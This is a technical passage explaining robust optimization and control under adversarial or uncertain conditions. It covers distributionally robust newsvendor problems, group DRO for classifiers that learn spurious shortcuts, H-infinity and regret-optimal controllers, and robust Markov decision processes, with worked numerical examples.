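| Limit on total probability shifted | Gap between highest and lowest cost |
| Limit on how much any one probability can grow | Gap between average and lowest cost |
| Wasserstein distance | Steepest rise in cost as the data change |

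Gotoh and colleagues show how much the choice of uncertainty set matters with the example of a shop that buys an item for 2, sells it for 10 and pays 4 for each unmet request. They drew 100 demands from a distribution that is usually low but occasionally very high. The order with the best average was 24. A smooth-divergence set raised the order to 44 to protect against running out when demand is high. A set that limited how much each probability could grow lowered it to 18, which left the shop more exposed to high demand than with no robustness. A Wasserstein set would have left the order at 24 over a wide range of radii, because its penalty is the same for every order between the lowest and highest recorded demands.

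Cutting the shop's sensitivity by 10%, from 211 to 190, reduced its expected profit by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. Ordering 44 brought the sensitivity down only to 186 and left a profit of 3.3. When robustness costs this much profit, Gotoh and colleagues suggest changing the problem, for instance by paying the supplier a fee for the right to return unsold stock.

Results were better in Kocuk's newsvendor problem, where ordering a unit costs 1, each unit of unmet demand costs 2 and each leftover unit costs 1. Kocuk used 100 random demands to choose the order quantity at each radius and another 100 from the same distribution to test it. The radius below is given as a share of the largest possible divergence.

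| Demand | Radius | Order | Average cost | Standard deviation | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 0 | 4 | 8.08 | 2.92 | 13.80 |
| | 10% | 5 | 8.67 | 2.22 | 12.80 |
| | 25% | 6 | 9.53 | 1.94 | 12.00 |
| Poisson, mean 5 | 0 | 4 | 7.59 | 3.04 | 13.60 |
| | 5% | 5 | 7.73 | 2.40 | 12.60 |
| | 20% | 6 | 8.44 | 1.86 | 12.00 |

In both cases, ordering a fifth unit saves 1.00 on the worst days. It adds 0.59 to the average cost under uniform demand and 0.14 under Poisson demand. If an opponent could turn an ordinary day into one of the worst, the extra unit would break even if this happened on about 37% of days in the uniform case and 12% in the Poisson case.

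In a second problem, Kocuk compared one cheap central warehouse with two more expensive ones close to the customers. With Poisson demand, switching to the two warehouses raised the average cost from 24.96 to 24.99 but lowered the cost in the worst tenth of cases from 29.89 to 26.34. Protection added little to the average cost because this problem happened to have a quite different plan that was almost as cheap on average.

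These tests drew new demand from the same distribution as the training data, so they measure how much average performance a robust decision gives up and how much it reduces the harm from ordinary bad luck. A robust decision can also do better on average on new data, but Gotoh and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed and that any gain is likely to be small.

### Training a classifier for its worst group

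Neural networks were a harder test for DRO. A network trained for average accuracy often learns a shortcut, such as recognizing waterbirds by the water behind them, and fails on pictures where the shortcut is wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this with Waterbirds, a dataset they built by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

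Their method, *group DRO*, divides the data into groups (here, each combination of bird and background) and takes every possible mixture of the groups as the ambiguity set. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture has a higher loss than the worst group. Training alternates between increasing the weights of high-loss groups and adjusting the network to reduce the weighted loss.

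At first, group DRO barely helped, because large networks can memorize their training data, and a network with no training errors has no worst group to improve. On CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, networks trained the ordinary way and networks trained with group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then used much stronger regularization or stopped training early, so that the networks could no longer memorize everything. The third task below, MultiNLI, is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is to look for words like "never". Reweighting means sampling every group equally often.

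| Test accuracy (%) | Average: ordinary | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: reweighting | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

An opponent who could choose which group each picture came from would reduce a classifier's accuracy to its worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, group DRO loses 3.5 points of accuracy without such an opponent and gains 27.7 with one, so its overall average is higher once the opponent supplies more than about 11% of the pictures.

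Group DRO's advantage shrank when Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) later tried 50 random combinations of training settings for every method in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Ordinary training now reached 85.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 79.7% in CelebA. Across four benchmarks, ordinary training averaged 73.5%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO. Discarding data until all the groups were the same size averaged 78.8% and trained about seven times faster. Group DRO was clearly ahead only on MultiNLI.

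Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing which groups to worry about, and less from worst-case training.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* about a method that takes even less compute, which retrains only the final layer of an ordinary network on fresh data. The method helps mainly because the groups are better balanced in the fresh data than in the original data. When they aren't, it doesn't improve on ordinary training.

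Group DRO is still useful. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that it generally corrected networks more fully than last-layer retraining on balanced data, though it took longer. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), group DRO lowered the loss of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a modified weighting scheme cut the average loss per group by a further 34%.

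### When an opponent picks the distribution

As in robust optimization, the guarantee holds even against an adaptive adversary who has studied the decision, but only if the distribution the adversary produces is in the set.

Planners usually make the set large enough to cover errors in the data. Gotoh and colleagues describe a common approach, which is to choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with a probability of, say, 95%. For two possible outcomes and $n$ records, the usual large-sample approximation gives a radius of about $1.92/n$ at that probability.

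Suppose the guard follows this rule. After 100 nights of records, the radius is 0.019, and the set includes distributions in which more than 37.5% of attacks hit the large site. Above that share, guarding the large site is better, and the guard's best protection against the whole set is the 0.625 mix, which loses an average of 3.75 to any attacker. After 200 nights with the same 30% pattern, the radius is only 0.0096, and no distribution in the set has more than 36.5% of attacks hitting the large site. The guard therefore stands at the small site every night, which keeps the average loss to at most 3.65 for every distribution in the set, but an attacker who notices can hit the large site and cause a loss of 10.

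The guard with more data is therefore worse protected. The extra records shrink the radius because they reduce uncertainty about how attackers used to behave, but they carry no information about how attackers will respond to the new policy. A planner who expects an adaptive adversary has to size the set by what that adversary could do, as with the budget $\Gamma$ in robust optimization.

Group DRO has the same limitation. It protects against any change in the groups' proportions, but it assumes that the pictures within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) found that existing methods failed consistently when the examples within a small group changed between training and testing, even if the only change was a different split of the same data. The paper adds a Wasserstein set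 around each group, with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group of $n_g$ examples, so that smaller groups get more protection. Its tests covered shifts in the data, but a live opponent could search for worse ones.

### When the distribution reacts to the decision

Some distributions respond to the decision without anyone choosing the worst case. Drivers change their routes after a traffic forecast, and loan applicants change their behavior to suit a credit score. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem *performative prediction*. They write the distribution as $D(x)$, a function of the decision, so the planner's true objective is

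$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(x)}[\ell(x,Z)]$$

Practitioners commonly retrain on fresh data whenever the old model stops working. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data distribution reacts weakly enough to the model and the loss function has enough curvature around its minimum. The guard's losses are linear, so the proof doesn't apply.

Suppose attackers slowly adapt to where the guard stands. Eventually, 70% of attacks go to the large site if the guard always stands at the small one, but only 10% do if the guard always stands at the large one. The guard starts at the small site because of the old 30% figure and ends up losing 7 a night. Based on the new records, the guard expects to lose only 1.8 at the large site and moves there, but the attackers shift back and the loss becomes 5.4. The guard then expects to lose only 1 at the small site and returns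 to it. This cycle can continue forever, with an average loss of 6.2 over the two positions.

If the share of attacks on the large site falls linearly as the guard spends more time there, the guard's best policy is to be there on 58% of nights, for an average loss of 3.73 a night. The worst-case mix loses 3.75, so knowing exactly how attackers react saves only 0.02 a night.

A robust version of the problem lets the ambiguity set itself depend on the decision, which is the subject of *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018):

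$$\min_x \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$$

The guard can center $\mathcal{P}(x)$ on the predicted reaction and allow for some error. If the prediction might be wrong by five percentage points or more in either direction, the best policy is the 0.625 mix again.

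## What does robust control guarantee, and what does it give up?

A *controller* continuously corrects a system as it drifts, as an autopilot does to keep an aircraft level. Engineers call the controlled system the *plant*. In *feedback control*, the controller measures the plant's *state*, such as the aircraft's speed and pitch, and uses that measurement to choose its next action. *Disturbances* are outside influences on the plant, such as gusts.

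Take a plant whose state is a single number $x$, which the controller tries to keep at zero:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u + w$$

Here $u$ is the control action and $w$ is the disturbance. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially, like the tilt of a broom balanced on its end. The running cost $x^2 + u^2$ penalizes both deviations and effort. The controller applies $u = -kx$, where $k$ is its *gain*. Deviations then shrink at the rate $k - 1$, so the gain has to exceed 1.

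### The best average, and its missing margin

Suppose $w$ is *white noise*, which is random and unrelated from one moment to the next. With noise of unit intensity, the long-run average cost is

$$\frac{1+k^2}{2(k-1)}$$

This cost is lowest at $k = 1+\sqrt{2} \approx 2.414$, where it also equals 2.414. If the sensors are noisy too, the controller must first estimate the state, and the best estimator is a *Kalman filter*. Combining this filter with the best gain gives *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. Control theorists also call average-optimal design *H2 control*, after the norm it minimizes.

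The scalar controller tolerates quite large errors in the model, staying stable as long as its actuator delivers more than 41% of the intended action. Any average-optimal controller that measures the whole state can lose up to half of its actuator strength without becoming unstable. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) settled an open question by showing that average-optimal controllers that rely on a Kalman filter have no such guaranteed margin.

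The counterexample is a plant with two state variables and one noisy sensor. Let $q$ be the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise driving the plant relative to the sensor noise. The control gain and the filter gain are then proportional to

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

The system becomes unstable if the actuator's strength exceeds the modeled value by more than a fraction $1/(fd)$. This margin is 5.6% with $q = \sigma = 1$ and 0.7% with $q = \sigma = 100$, and it approaches zero as $q$ and $\sigma$ grow. Engineers had often raised both values to try to make a controller less sensitive to errors. Doyle showed that an LQG controller can be fragile even though it is optimal on average, so designers have to check the margins of each controller separately.

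### A game against the disturbance

*H-infinity control* drops the noise model. The disturbance can be anything with finite *energy*, which means a finite value of $\int w^2\,dt$. Starting from $x = 0$, the controller must satisfy

$$\int (x^2 + u^2)\,dt \;\le\; \gamma^2 \int w^2\,dt$$

for every such disturbance. The number $\gamma$ limits how far the controlled plant can amplify a disturbance.

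*On the Regret of H∞ Control* (Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros, 2022) describes H∞ design as a zero-sum game. The controller minimizes the cost minus $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy, and an opponent chooses the disturbance $w$ to maximize the same quantity. The disturbance can be arbitrarily large, but the $\gamma^2$ term penalizes its energy.

For the scalar plant, completing the square solves the game. For any number $p$,

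$$x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2 + \frac{d}{dt}\left(p x^2\right) = (u + px)^2 - \gamma^2\left(w - \frac{p x}{\gamma^2}\right)^2 + \left[1 + 2p - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right)p^2\right]x^2$$

Now choose the positive $p$ that makes the square bracket zero:

$$1 + 2p - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right)p^2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 - 1/\gamma^2}}{1 - 1/\gamma^2}$$

This is a *Riccati equation*, which has a matrix version for plants with many state variables. The controller's best choice is $u = -px$, so $p$ is the gain. With this choice, the only term left on the right-hand side is minus a square, so no disturbance can make the cost exceed $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance's energy. When $\gamma$ is infinite, the equation gives the average-optimal gain.

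The opponent's best choice is $w = px/\gamma^2$, which pushes the state further in the direction it has already moved. The two choices form a saddle point, so neither side needs to randomize, unlike in the example of the guard with two sites. The guarantee therefore holds against an adaptive adversary who knows the controller and watches the state.

Solving the equation for several values of $\gamma$ gives the following designs. The last column shows the running cost under a steady push of $w = 1$, which equals the square of the worst-case amplification.

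| Design | Gain | Average cost under noise | Increase | Worst-case amplification | Cost under a steady push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-optimal | 2.414 | 2.414 | – | 1.85 | 3.41 |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 3.10 | 2.53 | 5% | 1.55 | 2.41 |
| $\gamma = 1.5$ | 4.05 | 2.85 | 18% | 1.37 | 1.87 |
| $\gamma = 1.2$ | 7.01 | 4.17 | 73% | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| $\gamma = 1.05$ | 22.0 | 11.55 | 378% | 1.05 | 1.10 |

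The worst-case amplification is $\sqrt{1+k^2}/(k-1)$. This is less than $\gamma$, which is only an upper bound. No gain can reduce the amplification to 1.

Making the controller more robust raises the average cost only slightly at first, but much more later. Moving from the average-optimal design to $\gamma = 2$ lowers the cost under a steady push by about 1 and raises the average cost under noise by 0.11. Moving from $\gamma = 2$ to $\gamma = 1.2$ lowers the cost under the push by about 1 again, but raises the average cost by 1.65. The average cost curve is flat at the average-optimal gain, so a small increase in gain barely raises the average cost but immediately improves the worst case. At high gains, most of the control effort goes into reacting to noise, and there is little amplification left to remove.

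Suppose an opponent sometimes replaces the noise with a steady push of 1. The $\gamma = 2$ design then performs better on average overall than the average-optimal design if this happens more than about 10% of the time. For the $\gamma = 1.2$ design, the threshold is 46%. If the push is twice as strong, the thresholds fall to 3% and 18%.

### Wrong models and aversion to risk

The same bound protects against errors in the model. An error acts like a disturbance that depends on what the plant is doing, so it forms a loop with the controlled plant. George Zames's *small-gain theorem* (1966) guarantees that such a loop is stable if the amplifications around it multiply to less than 1. A controller that keeps amplification below $\gamma$ therefore keeps the plant stable under any stable model error whose amplification is below $1/\gamma$ (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019, *Policy Optimization for H2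 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*).

In the scalar example, the average-optimal controller is safe against errors up to 0.54 in size, and the $\gamma = 1.2$ controller against errors up to 0.85. Suppose the actuator delivers only half of the intended action and deviations grow at a rate of 1.21 instead of 1. This error, of size 0.54, brings the average-optimal controller, whose gain is 2.414, to the edge of instability, because $1.21 - 0.5 \times 2.414$ is almost zero. A gain of 3.10 still returns the state to zero.

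H-infinity control is also equivalent to a way of being cautious about pure chance. *Risk-sensitive control*, which goes back to a 1973 paper by David Jacobson, keeps the noise model but penalizes high costs exponentially. If $C_T$ is the total cost up to time $T$, the controller minimizes the long-run value of

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta C_T/2}\right] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\left\{\mathbb{E}[C_T] + \frac{\beta}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}[C_T]\right\}$$

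where $\beta > 0$ sets the aversion to risk and the approximation holds when $\beta$ is small. The formula for the worst distribution in a KL ambiguity set contains the same kind of exponential average.

Keith Glover and Doyle found in 1988 that this cost is defined only for controllers whose worst-case amplification is below $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, a constraint that Zhang and colleagues restate. For the average-optimal scalar controller, the cost becomes infinite once $\beta$ reaches 0.29. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) proves that every H-infinity problem with $\gamma$ above the lowest attainable value is equivalent to a risk-sensitive problem and to a zero-sum game. So a worst-case controller can make sense even without an opponent, if its owner dislikes variation in cost enough.

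### Less cautious designs

Many control engineers think H-infinity design is too cautious for ordinary use. *Robust and Gain-Scheduling H2 Control Techniques for LFT Uncertain and Parameter-Dependent Systems* (2026) describes it as too cautious when disturbances are random rather than hostile. *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements* (2025) objects to designing for the worst combination of uncertain parameters, which is often extremely unlikely. It replaces the worst case with *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

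*Mixed H2/H-infinity design* minimizes the average cost subject to a ceiling on amplification. If the ceiling for the scalar plant is 2, the best controller is the average-optimal one, whose amplification is 1.85. If the ceiling is 1.2, the best gain is 6.39, which raises the average cost by 61% instead of 73%. But the usual methods minimize an upper bound on the average cost, which is easier to handle, and for this plant they return the same gains as the Riccati equation. The two goals can also apply to different quantities. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) uses one set of outputs to measure ordinary performance and another to enforce robustness.

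*Regret-optimal control* applies the idea of minimax regret. Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, compare the controller with a clairvoyant one that sees the whole disturbance in advance, and minimize the largest difference in cost:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{\|w\| \le 1} \; \Big[\text{cost}(\pi, w) - \min_{\pi'} \text{cost}(\pi', w)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ can use only past disturbances, $\pi'$ can also use future ones, and $\|w\|^2$ is the disturbance energy. In the scalar example, a clairvoyant controller facing a steady disturbance of 1 would hold both $x$ and $u$ at −0.5 and have a cost of 0.5, so the average-optimal controller's regret is about 2.9. Regret gives less weight to disturbances that would lead to a high cost even for a clairvoyant controller. The resulting controller is the average-optimal one plus a correction based on past disturbances.

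H-infinity control in effect forecasts the worst-case disturbance, so it can incur regret when a different disturbance occurs. Karapetyan and colleagues prove that this regret is at most $k_1 g + k_2 g^2$, where $g$ is the size of the difference between the worst-case disturbance and the actual one, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. The regret is zero if the worst case occurs. They also study an optimistic controller, which assumes a given forecast is correct. Its regret bound is strictly lower for a forecast error of the same size.

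### What the designs cost on model aircraft

*Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (Hajar, Sabag and Hassibi, 2023) compares all three designs on two randomly generated plants and two standard aircraft models, AC15 and AC5, with noisy sensors. Each entry below gives the average cost under white noise, then the highest cost per unit of disturbance energy.

| Plant | Average-optimal | Regret-optimal | H-infinity |
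|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unstable | 5.69 / 7.90 | 6.71 / 4.07 | 7.00 / 3.69 |
| Random, on the edge of stability | 4.50 / 6.87 | 6.11 / 3.76 | 6.66 / 3.38 |
| AC15 | 343 / 1,054 | 434 / 578 | 497 / 477 |
| AC5 | 269 / 2,858 | 1,048 / 1,277 | 1,187 / 1,166 |

On AC15, the H-infinity controller cuts the worst case by 55% but raises the average cost by 45%. The regret-optimal controller cuts the worst case by 45% and raises the average cost by only 26%. On AC5, the H-infinity controller cuts the worst case by a similar 59%, but its average cost is 4.4 times that of the average-optimal controller. The regret-optimal controller's average cost is not much lower, at 3.9 times.

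How much average performance robust control gives up also depends on what the controller can measure. When Sabag and colleagues tested AC15 with perfect measurements, the H-infinity controller had 88 times the average cost of the average-optimal controller, and its worst case was only 19% lower. The regret-optimal controller's worst case was 16% lower, and its average cost was 17% higher. In two of the paper's other examples, the regret-optimal controller's average cost was much further from the lowest achieved, at 66 times on a helicopter model and 13 times on a chemical reactor model. These two results don't support the abstract's description of regret-optimal control as generally close to the best on both measures.

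Sabag and colleagues also simulated a Boeing 747 in level flight and averaged the costs over 30 trials. Under white noise, the average-optimal controller had the lowest cost. When they added a small constant push, the regret-optimal controller had the lowest cost. When they doubled the push's power, the H-infinity controller did best, and the regret-optimal controller's cost was only slightly higher. The average-optimal controller did badly in this last test, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers had chosen the direction of the push to hurt that controller most and did not design separate attacks on the other two.

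Regret can also be combined with an ambiguity set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon* (Kargin, Hajar and colleagues, 2023) minimizes the highest expected regret over a Wasserstein set of noise distributions. On three plants, with a radius of 0.05, the average-optimal controller came within 0.1% of the best possible result, while the H-infinity controller's regret was 6% to 154% higher. With a radius of 10, the average-optimal controller's regret was 21% to 40% above the best. The H-infinity controller did better than that on two of the plants but still worse on the third.

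Polatov and Sabag (2026) found in *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* that regret-optimal policies for systems with finitely many states usually perform somewhere between robust policies and those tuned for the average case, and sometimes better than both.

### Adjusting during operation

All of these designs fix the controller in advance, whereas *online control* adjusts it as disturbances arrive. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, developed an efficient algorithm that does nearly as well as a procedure chosen with full knowledge of the disturbances. The total shortfall against such a procedure, called regret, grew like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps in early algorithms of this kind. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) reduced this to roughly $\log T$ when the costs are known and quadratic.

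The fixed controllers in that comparison include both the H2 and the H-infinity controller. In the long run, the algorithm's average cost per step is therefore almost as low as that of whichever of the two better suits the actual disturbances, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether to expect noise or an attack.

The guarantee covers total cost over a long run, so it doesn't rule out serious damage while the algorithm is still learning. The comparison also holds the recorded disturbances fixed, so it ignores how an adaptive opponent would have responded to different actions, as ordinary regret did in the guard example.

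### Disturbances outside the guarantee

The H-infinity guarantee limits the damage per unit of disturbance energy, so an opponent with more energy can do more damage. The disturbance is measured by its total energy, though using its average power leads to the same controller. If the engineer knows only a limit on the disturbance's size at each moment, the matching worst-case method is *ℓ1 control*.

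The guarantee covers only disturbances that enter through the channels in the model. The scalar controller assumes a perfect measurement of $x$, so its value of $\gamma$ gives no protection against an opponent who falsifies the sensor reading. Engineers can include sensor errors in the disturbance, as Hajar and colleagues did, but the controller then has to guard against more and may perform worse in ordinary use.

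When the plant's parameters are also uncertain, the H-infinity policy is optimal only for the worst pair of disturbance and parameters. For other parameter values, a different policy may perform better even under the most damaging disturbance. In simulations, *Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems* (2023) found that a regret-minimizing policy often did better than the H-infinity policy under that disturbance.

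Real actuators also have limits, which the linear model leaves out. Suppose the scalar plant's actuator can't push harder than 1. The $\gamma = 1.2$ controller's command exceeds that limit once $x$ exceeds 0.14. Once $x$ exceeds 1, no controller can bring it back, because the deviation grows faster than the actuator can reduce it. An opponent that pushes the state past 1 can then stop, and the state will keep growing.

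## How is worst-case planning done over a sequence of decisions?

Robust control suits systems whose state changes smoothly and follows linear equations. In other problems the state changes in jumps, as when a machine breaks down or a shop sells a unit of stock. The standard model for these problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events.

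Suppose a factory has one machine. In a week when it works, the owner can run it fast and earn 20, or run it slowly and earn 15. After a fast week the machine breaks down with probability 0.2, and after a slow week with probability 0.1. A broken machine earns nothing, and each week the repair succeeds with probability 0.5. A reward next week is worth only $\gamma = 0.9$ times the same reward this week. (This *discount factor* has nothing to do with the $\gamma$ of H-infinity control.)

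The *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns on average from there on. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, where $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for the step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The equation reduces planning for the whole future to a choice about one step. *Value iteration* solves it by starting from any guess at the values, putting the guess into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The factory's best policy is always to run fast, which makes a working machine worth 150.7, compared with 128.9 under a policy of always running slowly.

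### The robust Bellman equation

Now suppose the owner is unsure of the transition probabilities. A fast week may cause a breakdown with any probability from 0.2 to 0.4, and the weekly chance of a successful repair may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. In a *robust MDP*, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from such a set. The idea dates back to 1973, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the modern method to two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. They add a minimization to the Bellman equation:

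$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the uncertainty set for action $a$ in state $s$. Planners usually define it as the set of distributions close to an estimate from data, as measured by the KL divergence, for instance, so the inner minimization is a small distributionally robust optimization problem.

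*Robust value iteration* works the same way as the ordinary kind. Start with a value of zero for both states. In the first round only this week's reward counts, so running fast is worth 20, running slowly is worth 15, and a broken machine is worth 0. In the second round the adversary wants the machine to break, so it sets the breakdown probability for a fast week to 0.4:

$$\text{fast: } 20 + 0.9\,(0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 0) = 30.8 \qquad \text{slow: } 15 + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 0) = 31.2$$

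Running slowly is now slightly better. For the broken machine, the adversary sets the chance of repair to 0.2, which gives $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 3.6$. The next round uses 31.2 and 3.6 as the new values.

| Round | Working, run fast | Working, run slowly | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 38.1 | 40.6 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 13.2 |
| Limit | 107.6 | 113.5 | 73.0 |

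Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the error still shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each round. After 45 rounds, every value is therefore within 1 of its limit.

The worst-case policy is therefore always to run slowly, which guarantees 113.5. Always running fast would earn 87.5 against the adversary. The slow policy earns 21.8 less than the fast one in ordinary conditions and 26.0 more against the adversary, so its average is higher if the adversary is present in more than about 46% of runs.

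### Who chooses, and when

The calculation let the adversary pick the breakdown probability independently of the repair probability. This assumption is called *rectangularity*, because a set in which each quantity varies independently is shaped like a rectangle or box. Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui assumed that the adversary chooses separately for every pair of state and action. In 2013 Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed that the method also works when the adversary chooses separately only for each state, so that one choice can affect all the actions in that state.

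Grand-Clément distinguishes the two versions by what the adversary, who chooses anew at every step, can see. In one version, the adversary sees the action first, so it chooses separately for each state and action, and the decision-maker never needs to randomize. In the other, it sees only the state, and randomizing can help, as it did for the guard with two sites.

One of his examples offers two actions, one for a prize worth 1 and the other for a prize worth 2. On each attempt, the adversary decides which action works. If the decision-maker picks the wrong one, they win nothing and both prizes halve for the next attempt. Always choosing the same action guarantees nothing, since the adversary can always make the other one work. Choosing the smaller prize with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 73%, on each attempt guarantees an average of about 0.85.

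The best policy also depends on whether the adversary can change its choice later. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the decision-maker faces this choice every second step. If the adversary must fix at the start which action is good, the decision-maker can try one at random, see where it leads, and choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this earns 4.29 on average, compared with 2.37 for tossing a coin every time. If the adversary can switch the two actions whenever it likes, past results don't show which action is good now, and tossing a coin is the best policy.

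An adversary who sees the state and chooses anew at each step gains nothing from being able to choose for all states at once, because only the current state's probabilities matter at that step. Grand-Clément proves that against such an adversary, every uncertainty set is equivalent to the smallest rectangular set containing it. Rectangularity therefore accurately describes an adaptive adversary who can choose freely at every step. It is too pessimistic when the unknown probabilities are fixed or the adversary's resources are limited.

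### When everything can go wrong at once

Suppose a saboteur can tamper with either the machine or the repair shop, but has to pick one at the start and stick with it. The two probabilities are now *coupled*, since they can't both be at their worst.

| Value of a working machine | Nothing goes wrong | Saboteur picks one target | Both at their worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run fast | 150.7 | 120.9 | 87.5 |
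| Always run slowly | 128.9 | 113.5 | 113.5 |

Running fast is better against this saboteur, but an owner who plans with the rectangular set will run slowly to guard against a combination that can't occur. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) notes that replacing any coupled set with the rectangular set around it can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it.

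Coupling is common in practice. According to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), it arises when the transition probabilities depend on shared parameters, or when a planner estimates them jointly and draws one confidence region around them all. The rectangular set can be much larger than the coupled set. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares a coupled set to a ball and the rectangular set to the cube around it. The ratio of the cube's volume to the ball's grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which here is the number of states.

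Planners accept the extra caution because coupled sets are hard to work with. For a general set, even computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Grand-Clément shows this with the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once. The adversary minimizes reward by keeping the process away from the one rewarding state for as long as possible, and the longest possible detour is a route that visits every point once. The best policy for a coupled set may also have to depend on the whole history, not just the current state.

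One way to relax rectangularity is to limit how often the adversary can interfere. The *lightning does not strike twice* model lets the adversary depart from the normal probabilities at most $k$ times. The planner adds the number of remaining departures to the state, and value iteration works again on this larger problem.

If the factory's adversary can interfere only once, running fast is still best and a working machine is worth 145.8, only 4.9 less than with no adversary. Running fast remains best while the adversary has six or fewer departures left. With seven or more, the owner should run slowly until only six remain. This limit on departures resembles the budget $\Gamma$ in robust optimization, except that the adversary uses it up over time and the owner adjusts as it runs down. Grand-Clément points out that the owner has to know how many departures have already happened, which is difficult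 in practice. The owner may not be able to tell, because a breakdown after a fast week could be sabotage or bad luck.

Other researchers have looked for coupled sets that work with the Bellman equation directly. In *factor models*, for example, a few shared distributions generate all the transition probabilities. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, these models are as easy to solve as rectangular ones, but they give every policy the same worst-case value as the rectangular set around them. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves more generally that any coupled set compatible with the Bellman equation is equivalent to some rectangular set. A planner who wants less caution therefore has to give up the simple equation or, as in the lightning model, enlarge the state.

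### How much data a robust policy needs

So far the planner has known the normal transition probabilities. Theorists who study learning usually assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, learning an ordinary policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes a number of draws that grows roughly like

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

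Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 thus multiplies the data needed by about a thousand.

Learning a robust policy can take more or less data than learning an ordinary one, depending on the uncertainty set. For an adversary that can shift up to a share $\sigma$ of the probability at each step, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a robust policy needs the same amount of data as an ordinary one when $\sigma$ is small compared with $1-\gamma$, and no more when $\sigma$ is larger. An adversary that can always push the process toward the worst state narrows the difference in value between good and bad states, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

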